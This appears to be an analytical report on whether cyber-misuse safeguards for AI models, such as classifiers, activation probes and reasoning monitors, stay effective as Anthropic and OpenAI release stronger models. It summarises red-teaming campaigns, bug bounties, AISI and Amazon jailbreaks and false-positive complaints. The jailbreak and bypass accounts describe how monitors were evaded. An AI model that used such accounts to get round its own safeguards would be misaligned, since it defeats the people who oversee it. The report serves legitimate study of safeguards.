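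Anthropic reran Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the revised version to compare them fairly. Fable 5.1 was more capable than Fable 5 and resisted the attacker about as well. This is encouraging evidence that Anthropic could keep its safeguards effective through a modest gain in capability, which is the direction of change that matters for the April plan.

This evidence still does not show that an unchanged classifier would have remained effective. Between the two releases, Anthropic changed the rule on source code and updated the safeguards to reduce false positives. It also needed a probe suited to the new model. The updated system remained effective, which fits the weak reading.

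### The stand-in design

Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 in its largest red-teaming exercise, with the same text classifier and a probe refitted on the same training data. Many people could then take part in a public test without all of them getting access to an unreleased model.

Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems, and Anthropic ran the exercise as a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find. In a public competition, anyone who met the entry conditions could attack the stand-in. A smaller private competition used Fable 5 itself. Participants worked in a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and had to get the tested model to do all the important intellectual work in a task.

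| Competition | Model attacked | Volume by early June | Universal jailbreaks | Task-specific successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Opus 4.8 stand-in | About 100,000 attempts | 0 | 2 |
| Private | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic estimates that the public attempts took about 1,000 hours. Both successes were on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. The private competition was so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

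#### How much the two competitions reveal about transfer

Together, the competitions are the closest thing to a published transfer test, because the two models' safeguards differed only in the refitted probe. If the same attackers had made the same number of attempts on each model, a difference in their success rates would have been evidence of what changes when the classifier protects a stronger model.

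But the private competition was too small for a useful comparison. At a rate of two successes in 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce an average of 0.04 successes, and there would be a 96% chance of seeing none. If Fable 5 had been ten times easier to break per attempt, the chance of seeing none would still have been 67%. If it had been fifty times easier, the chance would have been about 14%.

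This calculation assumes that an attempt in one competition equals a submission in the other, which may be wrong. Anthropic required participants in the private competition to verify their identities, so the two groups may also have differed in skill. A small group of experts can learn more from 2,000 submissions than a large group of amateurs can. The zero result is some evidence against a catastrophic failure on Fable 5, but it doesn't show that the safeguards worked equally well on both models.

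Anthropic listed several limits of the test. Participants could not use the API, the interface through which software calls a model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The verification rules and the test's short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable 5. The stand-in's safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's, because each model had its own probe.

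#### The assumption behind a stand-in

The public results are evidence about Fable 5 only if the safeguards perform similarly on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Whether they do is a version of the question this report is about. A developer that tests a weaker model to show that a stronger one is safe assumes that protection doesn't depend much on the model behind the classifier. If that assumption is wrong, even a low success rate across 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 is little evidence about Fable 5.

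Testing on Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 could understate or overstate the risk. Fable 5 may carry out a disguised request that Opus 4.8 would answer badly, in which case the tests would understate the risk. They would overstate it if Fable 5's finished exploits are easier to recognise than Opus 4.8's partial ones.

The stand-in's probe may also perform differently from the other model's, because one model's activations may separate harmful from harmless work more clearly. Reporting both probes' recall on the same examples would show whether the stand-in's probe was a good match.

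A stand-in is still useful for finding weaknesses. If an attack succeeds against the classifier on Opus 4.8, Anthropic can try it on Fable 5 and fix the problem before release. Successful attacks are worth investigating even if the two models behave differently. However, if no attacks succeed on Opus 4.8, it is hard to infer from this how the classifier will perform on Fable 5.

### Outside experts

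The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tried to bypass the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Its findings, which Anthropic published in the Fable 5 card, are less reassuring than the bug bounty results. Within a few hours, AISI's staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

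After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task with tools, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task from start to finish. AISI was still developing the attack when Fable 5 came out and thought further changes might make the attack work on long tasks too.

AISI warned against using its progress to compare Fable 5 with other models. The results were interim and came from a short test, and staff had to adapt their methods to long tasks, which they had not tested in this way before. Testers whose methods already suited such tasks might have needed less time. Comparing these results with AISI's work on older safeguards therefore can't show whether protection improved or declined.

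Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. AISI's result meets that standard if the classifiers fail only when the model reliably completes long tasks for an attacker, but not if answers to single questions also count as failures. The right definition depends on the attacker, because a beginner may need the model to do the whole job, whereas an expert might benefit from one good answer about a difficult step.

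Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests, both plain and using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. The partner rated the safeguards more robust than any others it had tested, including those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This is compatible with AISI's success, because Anthropic can train its classifiers on public jailbreaks, while AISI's staff had time to develop an attack for this system. The two results suggest that recall on known attacks is a poor guide to recall on new ones.

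#### Results on the stand-in

Most of the companies that Anthropic hired also tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, using an approach it had found on an earlier version of the safeguards and adapted in five days to the version that Anthropic launched. It also succeeded at several simpler tasks, but its methods failed on others. It spent about five more days on a separate technique and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks.

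The Firefox result shows that updating the safeguards can slow attackers without fully removing a weakness. Because the classifier changed while the guarded model stayed in the same class, the result doesn't show how much work an attacker would need if a new model were paired with the same text classifier.

Trajectory Labs worked mainly on the stand-in, and AISI worked separately on Fable 5. Both found that single answers were easier to obtain than complete long tasks. This is modest evidence that the safeguards had similar strengths and weaknesses on the two models. The testers had different skills, tasks and amounts of time, so their results can't show whether the miss rates were similar.

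10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and did not succeed. ALICE, another company in the exercise, could not get Opus 4.8 to complete any of the tasks, but it noticed that the safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. Such inconsistency would be expected near a threshold, where a small change in the score decides the outcome. Decisions on these requests are also the most likely to change when a developer refits a probe, so a transfer test should report results for borderline requests separately.

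### The same testers on later models

Anthropic hired several of the same companies to test Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs used the same set of example tasks each time, which makes the results easier to compare than if different testers had run separate exercises.

| Tester | Fable 5's safeguards | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About ten days described; one Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, on the stand-in | About 100 hours; one task completed | About 74 hours; no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
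| 10a Labs | About 20 hours; no success | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker; no success | Over 6,700 prompts; no output usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Ran the two bug bounties | Automated attacker, 150 attempts per task; no success | Automated attacker; no working exploit in 24 scenarios |

The companies did not become more successful as the models improved, which would have been worrying. But the testers gained experience between exercises, and Anthropic used their earlier findings to update the safeguards. The stable result could therefore mean that detection transferred well or that the updates kept pace with the attackers. The testers' effort also varied, and Anthropic measured it in hours for some exercises and in prompts for others.

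Anthropic tested a snapshot of Opus 5 saved before training was complete. It said that its safeguards generally work equally well across snapshots of a model and that it was confident the results applied to the released version. This is also a claim that safeguards carry over, but across a much smaller change than from one model to the next.

The claim may well be right, since two late snapshots can differ very little. But in the laboratory studies, further training lowered the recall of some frozen probes. Anthropic could support its claim by running the same examples through the safeguards on both snapshots and reporting the recall and false positive rates. This would take little work because it needs no new red-teaming.

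#### When a successful attack contains no miss

Trajectory Labs' work on Fable 5.1 shows that a result can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The company reported 11 possible breaks in four tasks. Anthropic examined the conversations and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. One case involved finding and repairing a flaw. Six of the other ten produced no working exploit, and four produced exploits that a less capable model had also contributed to.

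The classifier made no error in these conversations under Anthropic's rules, so none of the four exploits lowers its recall. An outside observer might still count them as failures of the safeguards, because the testers got a working attack. Anthropic argued that the weaker model had supplied the critical steps, and said it expected less capable models to produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If Anthropic is right, Fable 5.1 gave the testers little uplift. Repeating the four tasks with only the weaker model would test this.

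A policy might allow the same explanation or small program on both models, but the more capable model's version may be more useful to someone assembling an attack. The classifier could still block every prohibited exchange while the permitted ones provide more help. Testing whether the classifier still works on the new model therefore requires some tests that grade the final outcome as well as each decision to block.

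Gray Swan also used an automated attacker to put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions to Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information on two dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones, though its true success rate on harmful questions could still be as high as 3.6%. In the 24 scenarios with vulnerable code, it sometimes got Fable 5.1 to identify or demonstrate a flaw, both of which the new policy permits, but it never got a working exploit.

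Anthropic said that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak on Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. It rates severity by how much uplift a jailbreak gives, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. A critical jailbreak would score high on all four. The statement therefore does not rule out narrower failures, such as those that AISI and Trajectory Labs found, or weaknesses that appear only after release, such as the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported in June.

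### What changed along with the model

The largest improvement in these tests came between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, when Anthropic changed the data, safety margin and staffing along with the model. Those changes could have hidden a loss of recall.

Suppose an Opus 4.7 classifier caught 80% of a set of harmful requests on its own model, but only 60% when Anthropic moved it unchanged to Fable 5. New training data might then raise the rate to 85%, and a wider margin might raise it to 95%. The published comparison would be 80% against 95%, just as it could be if the unchanged classifier had still caught 80% on Fable 5. Only a test on Fable 5 before the improvements could show whether the move had made the classifier less effective.

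The improvements made sense for safety, since a developer preparing a release has good reason to fix a weakness as soon as it finds one rather than launch a poor classifier just to get a clean comparison. Anthropic could make the comparison privately, without affecting users, by saving a copy of the old system and testing it before starting work on the new one.

#### Tasks beyond the older models

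The red-team tasks leave a different gap because they exclude work that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic designed them for models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 so that a failed attempt would usually mean the safeguards had worked. On harder tasks, testers could fail even with no blocks in place, because the target model might lack the skill to finish.

Transfer is most doubtful for longer and harder operations, because the old model's traffic gives a classifier few examples of them to train on. If the safeguards stop 95% of prohibited cybersecurity tasks on Fable 5, they could stop a higher or lower share of these operations.

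Anthropic could use harder tasks and still keep the benefit of its design. It could first run them on Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, and keep only the tasks that Mythos 5 usually completes without blocks but Opus 4.8 does not. A lack of skill would then be unlikely to explain a failed attack on Fable 5. This would take more computing power, but Anthropic already has the models and the test environments.

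ExploitBench includes work that the older models could rarely finish. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 2 exploits in 410 runs. But the benchmark's purpose is stated openly, and the red-teamers who tried to hide their purpose used tasks chosen for weaker models. AISI could choose its own tasks and may have included harder ones, but its interim findings don't report those separately. The system cards therefore don't show how often the classifiers fail to catch skilled attackers who conceal work that only the stronger model can do.

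## What live use has shown

Tests before release cover the attacks that testers think of and have time to try. Live use also exposes the classifiers to the everyday work of programmers and security teams, and to criminals who don't reveal their intent. In the months after April 2026, Anthropic received many reports of wrongly blocked requests, and one bypass was widely publicised.

### Complaints about Opus 4.7

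Developers objected to the blocks on Opus 4.7 soon after its release. SC Media reported that users blamed an updated classifier for a surge in false positives. They said the classifier had flagged ordinary software development, computational structural biology and teaching materials on cybersecurity. Some had complained on GitHub, where programmers report faults in Anthropic's coding tool. A user of Cursor, a code editor that runs models from several companies, started a forum thread called *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6 and was producing many false positives on legitimate code.

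Opus 4.6 had no blocking cyber safeguards, so almost any blocking system would have wrongly blocked more requests than it did. The complaints therefore reflect the introduction of blocking rather than its move from one model to another. Some are also about biology, which a different classifier covers. Even an exact count of complaints would not give a false positive rate without the number of harmless requests users sent.

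The complaints could still help Anthropic build later classifiers. When a user reports a wrong block and Anthropic confirms that the work was harmless, the company gains a corrected training example. Examples of debugging or secure coding should stay useful for a long time, because this work is harmless whichever model does it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the new classifiers extended its earlier ones and covered more, but it named no lesson from Opus 4.7. The weak reading of the April plan is plausible, though nobody outside the company can trace an improvement to a specific complaint.

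### Fable 5's first days

Fable 5's wider safety margin drew objections within a day. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quoted a complaint that the model rejected anything loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless request can trigger a switch to another model if it refers to a document that discusses attacks.

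The same classifier could wrongly block far more users on a stronger model, even if it is just as accurate per document. People give stronger models longer tasks, and the model reads more during a longer task. Suppose each harmless document has a 0.1% chance of triggering a block, independently of the others. A session in which the model reads 10 harmless documents has about a 1% chance of a wrong block, while one in which it reads 500 has about a 39% chance.

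Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. SecurityBrief quoted a tester who took the remaining 5% as a false positive rate and had seen legitimate security prompts blocked much more often. But that figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and it also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Because it is a share of all sessions, the rate for security work could be much higher. In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 sessions, 2,000 might involve security work. If 1,200 of these and 3,000 of the others had a fallback, the overall rate would be 4.2%, but the rate for security work would be 60%.

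Counting sessions also hides repeated blocks. After a fallback in Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. A session with one borderline request counts the same as one in which every request would have triggered the classifier.

Anthropic anticipated such objections in its launch post. It acknowledged that the blocks would frustrate some users, explained that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner, and promised to narrow them. Progress on cybersecurity was slow, and in September Anthropic still advised users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to expect high fallback rates on cyber tasks. It also charged for some blocked requests in the categories with the lowest false positive rates. These included biology, whose classifier Anthropic had narrowed in August, but not cybersecurity.

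### The June bypass

Researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the model's public release, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

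On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

#### Two readings of the report

Press accounts give the government's reasoning second-hand. CyberScoop reported that the Amazon findings and another researcher's claim to have bypassed the safeguards alarmed officials, who concluded that if researchers in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the administration, which was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

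Anthropic judged the bypass by what the researchers had obtained. It said the behaviour was routine defensive work that fell inside the safety margin, and that weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

Several outside experts supported this account. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen a copy of the findings, wrote that they did not involve mass exploitation. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter that Stamos organised, asking the government to reverse its decision. The signatories knew the field well, but they had an interest in keeping access to a useful tool.

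Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is compatible with the Amazon report, because a classifier can stop nearly all attacks and still have a gap that a skilled team finds quickly.

Anthropic's defence is weakest on the exploit demonstration. The list of blocked uses that Anthropic published after the redeployment includes automatic exploit generation. It makes an exception for flaws that other models can already find, but none for exploits. Read literally, the list means the classifiers should have blocked the demonstration, unless Anthropic does not count a small proof of concept, which security teams often use to understand and repair a flaw, as an exploit.

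The miss probably gave attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, so it would start at zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Anthropic can raise the rating at its discretion, but the published accounts of this case suggest no reason to do so. The government worried instead that a route that yields something harmless today might yield something dangerous if an adversary developed it further. Neither the low uplift nor the experts' letter rules that out.

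#### A gap in new coverage

The bypass would be a failure of transfer only if the older classifiers had blocked the same behaviour on Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8. Most of the behaviour was vulnerability finding, which the rules for Opus 4.8 allowed, so there was no earlier success to carry over. Anthropic had extended its blocks to more activities for the stronger model, and on the published evidence, the researchers mainly found an ordinary gap in that new coverage.

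The gap shows a limit of the April plan. Users of Opus 4.8, and probably of Opus 4.7, had no reason to disguise requests that the rules allowed. Anthropic could hardly have learned from their traffic how people would disguise such requests once it began to block them. To learn that in advance, it would have had to apply Fable 5's stricter rules to an Opus model in public use, not only in the stand-in tests it ran before release.

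The exploit demonstration is harder to interpret, because Opus 4.8 did block high-risk work by default. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could produce the same demonstration, but not whether their classifiers were running. If they were, the older systems had the same gap. Otherwise, the older classifiers might have blocked a request that Fable 5's classifiers allowed, which would be a small failure of transfer. Anthropic could find out by replaying the reported conversations on both models with their original safeguards.

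#### The price of the repair

The new classifier catches over 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, and Anthropic says that in the few cases it misses, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic trained the classifier to catch this technique, so the figure doesn't show how well it would catch unreported ones.

The repair took less than three weeks, which supports the view that a developer can fix a known weakness quickly after release. It also caused more false positives on coding requests. Moussouris had predicted this in June, writing that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

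Complaints after the relaunch matched her prediction. *False Positives*, a trade press article, reports that developers writing low-level software in C, C++ and Rust could trigger a block or a fallback with words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a prompt or project file. In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword marking code the compiler cannot fully check, so a classifier that reacts to it will flag a great deal of normal work. In one documented case, Fable 5 handed over to Opus when asked to look for unused lines of code.

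These cases involve the same model that Anthropic launched in June, so false positives can rise after a repair even when the model stays the same. A rise on a successor model is therefore weak evidence that its classifier transferred badly. The cases don't show how many of the false positives came from the new classifier and how many from the wide margin that was there from the start.

### The target moved after launch

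Anthropic then changed what the classifiers were meant to catch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can scan source code for vulnerabilities, but that scanning compiled binaries, generating exploits and penetration testing may trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic applied the same distinction between source code and binaries to Fable 5.1.

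| Model | Finding flaws in source code | Finding flaws in binaries | Flagged cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Fable 5 at launch | Blocked if high-uplift; otherwise partly blocked | Blocked if high-uplift; otherwise partly blocked | Sent to Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Allowed | Blocked | Sent to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | Allowed | Blocked | Sent to Opus 4.8 |

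When a user's binary scan triggers a fallback to Opus 4.8, the user may still get an answer, because that model allows vulnerability finding. The block on binaries therefore doesn't forbid the task, but it limits the answer to what the older model can do.

A classifier can look worse after such a change even if it behaves as before. Suppose Fable 5's original rules label 1,000 requests as harmful, including 300 searches of source code, and a classifier blocks 950 of them, including 290 of those searches, for a recall of 95%. The new rules permit the 300 searches. The unchanged classifier now blocks 660 of the 700 requests still labeled harmful, a recall of about 94%, but its 290 blocks on source code searches have become false positives. Retraining can remove these false positives but may also let some searches of binaries through, as happened to a small extent on Opus 5.

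The new rule is easier to apply than the old one, which depended on what other models could find, because it is usually obvious from the file whether the user has submitted source code or a binary. A rule based on file type should therefore need fewer label changes for a successor model.

Having the source code is a crude guide to a user's intent. The October revision of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives permission that covers vulnerabilities "in your own source code", but a classifier that reads only text can't establish who owns the code. Attackers can study open-source software freely, and they also steal private code. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes how intruders broke into servers that host software projects and took the repositories. With the new rule, Anthropic accepts that it will give such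 people more help in order to block fewer programmers who are checking their own work.

The treatment of malware analysis also became less clear. Anthropic's July list classed reverse engineering of malware as benign for Fable 5. By October, the company was warning that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advising professionals to apply for verified access. It may have changed the rule or only acknowledged that the classifiers often misclassify this work. Anyone comparing block rates between July and October would have to separate a rule change from classifier error.

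Anthropic has also begun considering "account trust signals" when it refines the Opus 5 safeguards. These signals describe the user, not the model's text or activations, so a developer could reuse them on a successor without retraining. But they would make a transfer test harder to interpret, because recall would depend partly on which accounts sent the harmful requests. Greater trust in known users or looser rules might also explain part of the drop in cyber blocks on Fable 5.2.

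### Misuse that Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was an attempt to copy its abilities, so the report describes no cyberattack carried out with Fable 5.

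The cyber cases on other models were serious. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. CyberScoop lists breaches linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal hacking group, and an operation run by Chinese undergraduates to produce exploits.

Not every such case is a miss by a blocking classifier. An attacker who used Opus 4.6 before April had no blocks to get past. Even on a later model, an attacker may have asked only for things the rules permit, such as help with ordinary code. To count a case as a miss, an analyst needs to know which model the attacker used, when, and whether the rules at that time prohibited the request.

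Fable 5 does not appear in the report's cyber cases, which is mildly encouraging. But the model was available for at most 66 of the 274 days the report covers, and investigators need time to discover an operation. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable or novel, so it might have left out a few minor ones on Fable 5. As Martin points out, it gave no overall figures for the scale of misuse.

Attackers may also have had little need for Fable 5. Help Net Security reports that the security company Acronis investigated one operator who had connected more than 10 AI models to scanning and exploitation tools. Someone with such a setup can send a step that one model blocks to another developer's model. If Fable 5's safeguards drive attackers to other models, the safeguards have protected Fable 5, but the lack of recorded misuse is then partly due to the available alternatives, which makes it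 weaker evidence that the classifiers would withstand a persistent attack.

Anthropic uses what it learns from misuse to improve detection. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules, over a period that began in March 2025, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise the work that AI does for them, which it calls orchestration, rather than by technical skill. The company updated its classifiers and expanded its probes to look for signs of this behaviour.

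This is one of the better arguments for the weak reading. The period began more than a year before the release of Opus 4.7, so some of the evidence came from older models. Anthropic still found it useful for new safeguards. How an operator coordinates many tasks may also change less between models than the replies do. However, the classifiers here were also updated versions, and the analysis does not report the old versions' recall on a newer model.

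### Why the misses stay hidden

Anthropic has a feedback button for users who are wrongly blocked and says their reports help it narrow the safeguards. An attacker who gets a useful answer would lose the method by reporting it. Researchers can submit jailbreaks through a programme Anthropic opened after the June suspension, but they report what they found themselves, not what criminals are using.

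If nearly all the feedback concerns false positives, a developer that follows it will keep loosening the blocks in later versions of the classifier and may not notice any resulting loss of recall. The June episode was an exception because Amazon's researchers exposed a gap, and Anthropic tightened the blocks in response. Unless the developer also measures misses directly, how strict a classifier becomes can depend on who happens to report a problem.

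With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks that are spread over many requests. When someone reports a technique, the company can search the stored conversations for earlier uses of it. But an attack may come to light months after the model helped with it, and Anthropic can't search conversations it has already deleted. Some organisations are also exempt from the retention rule.

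Reading stored conversations at random would find few harmful ones that the classifiers missed, because misuse is rare. If one allowed conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of containing one. Anthropic therefore has to search selectively with probes or other classifiers, which may miss the same conversations as the blocking system.

Cases discovered in other ways, such as through a victim or another company, avoid part of this problem. If investigators traced 50 attacks to prohibited requests on a guarded model and found that the classifier had flagged 40 of them, that would suggest a recall of 80% for attacks of this kind. The true figure could be lower, since people careful enough to avoid the classifier may also be better at avoiding investigators. To compare two models this way, Anthropic would need enough attacks traced to each,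 and its September report contains none traced to Fable 5.

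## OpenAI's record from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to guard increasingly capable models over the same months as Anthropic. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first programming model it treated as having "High" cyber capability. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model would remove obstacles that keep attackers from working at scale, but could not rule it out. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", a higher level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

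OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. Its record is therefore not a clean test of the strong reading, but it shows which parts of the safeguards a second developer kept and which it rebuilt.

### How the monitors changed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor modelled on the company's biology safeguards. A fast classifier checks only whether content is about cybersecurity. If it is, a language model called the safety reasoner assigns it to a category in a written list of threats. The list separates low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, much as Anthropic's categories do. The monitor can block content, and repeated flags count against the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it also sends high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 as a fallback.

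In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described an approach that builds on the one for GPT-5.3-Codex. With GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI kept the two tiers and used them to restrict more kinds of work, including large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and the development of exploits that chain several flaws. OpenAI then added classifiers that read the model's activations, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

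| Model | Monitor | What OpenAI states about carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Topic classifier, then safety reasoner | Design follows the biology monitor |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | The same two tiers, with wider restrictions | Same design; does not state whether it retrained either tier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra (July) | Activation classifiers added | New detectors; settings matched to each model |
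| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Activation classifiers, topic classifier and safety reasoner | Activation classifiers trained for Astra; topic classifier updated from GPT-5.5; does not state whether it retrained the reasoner |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September) | Same set of safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Reused as a set; does not state whether individual classifiers changed |

According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI is therefore a second developer to conclude, as the laboratory studies did, that a probe needs refitting for a new model. In higher-risk uses of Astra, these classifiers can pause a reply that looks likely to become harmful while a separate check decides whether to block it.

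Astra's first tier combines activation classifiers with the updated topic classifier and escalates a conversation if any of them flags it. A poor refit of the activation classifiers is therefore less damaging than it would be on Fable 5, where escalation depends on a probe alone. Suppose the topic classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and the activation classifiers' recall falls to 50% on a new model. The first tier would still escalate at least 90% of harmful requests, or 95% if the two kinds of classifier miss requests independently, while the activation classifiers alone would escalate 50%. However, escalating on any flag also sends more harmless conversations to the reasoner.

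GPT-6 Sol and Luna are the clearest case of reuse. OpenAI rated both models High, like their GPT-5.6 predecessors, and kept the same safeguards because of that rating. Sol's safeguards can't be identical software, because the activation classifiers have to be fitted to the new model. OpenAI had added those classifiers only to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, so GPT-6 Luna could in principle run with every detector unchanged. If OpenAI did this and measured both error rates before and after the change of model, it would directly test the strong reading, although only between two models with the same cyber rating.

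### Published error rates

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published separate results for each tier.

| Detector | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Prompts and replies representing live traffic, with synthetic labels | Over 90% of cyber content | Not given |
| Safety reasoner, on user prompts | Difficult examples labelled by security experts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Safety reasoner, on model replies | Difficult examples labelled by security experts | 88.8% | 24.1% |

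The difficult examples included borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The reasoner missed 22% of prompts and 11% of replies here, but it would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary harmful requests.

A precision of 24.1% means that the reasoner wrongly flagged about three replies for every one it flagged correctly. The false positive rate is a different measure, which depends on how many harmless replies were in the test. If the set had 100 harmful replies, the reasoner would have caught about 89 and wrongly flagged about 280. Those 280 would be 70% of the harmless replies if there were 400, but only 7% if there were 4,000. OpenAI said it had accepted low precision to catch more dangerous exchanges. It also warned that false alarms add to the number of reviews and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

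In the PDF edition of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gives no recall or precision for the cyber monitor, but it does report how often the model itself followed the cyber policy on difficult examples. The score on examples from live use fell from 0.964 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.928 for GPT-5.5, while the score on synthetic examples barely changed. The newer model therefore left slightly more of the difficult live cases for the monitor to stop.

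OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Better recall is unlikely to explain most of that increase. If the old safeguards caught even half of the harmful activity, perfect recall could at most double the number of correct blocks. The rest would have to come from stricter rules, a wider safety margin, more false positives or a change in what users asked for. OpenAI described the approach as more conservative and let users retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

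In a more direct comparison in the Astra card, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests. The test set combined borderline or high-risk cases from live traffic, conversations found by the company's investigators and synthetic examples. OpenAI also used it to score the two tiers together. This suggests that the reasoning monitor did not get worse over two generations of models, but OpenAI does not state whether it had retrained the monitor or how many of the test replies came from Astra. Because the tests preceded Astra's public release, the live examples probably came mostly from older models, so the result may not hold for Astra's own replies.

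OpenAI put much of its new effort for Astra into getting the model itself to refuse prohibited requests. With the production safeguards switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.0% for GPT-5.5. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks.

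### Red-teaming on older and newer models

The outcomes below come from the system cards and *Path to Astra*. GPU-hours are hours of computing on the equivalent of one Nvidia A100 chip.

| Safeguards tested | Testers and effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoner, on GPT-5.2 models | Experts seeking universal jailbreaks, 1,375 hours | 21 submissions, with 6 complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks |
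| GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoner, on GPT-5.2 models | Experts seeking missed violations, 2,151 hours | 279 reports, of which OpenAI confirmed 132 misses |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoner | AISI, about 10 hours | Universal jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of test requests within 200 tries |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, 6 hours | Universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.5, final settings | Outside experts | Safeguards blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from the campaigns |
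| GPT-5.6 | Automated search, over 700,000 GPU-hours | Universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI used to improve coverage |
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated search, about 200,000 GPU-hours in the part measured | New jailbreaks that gave help with exploits; OpenAI added mitigations |
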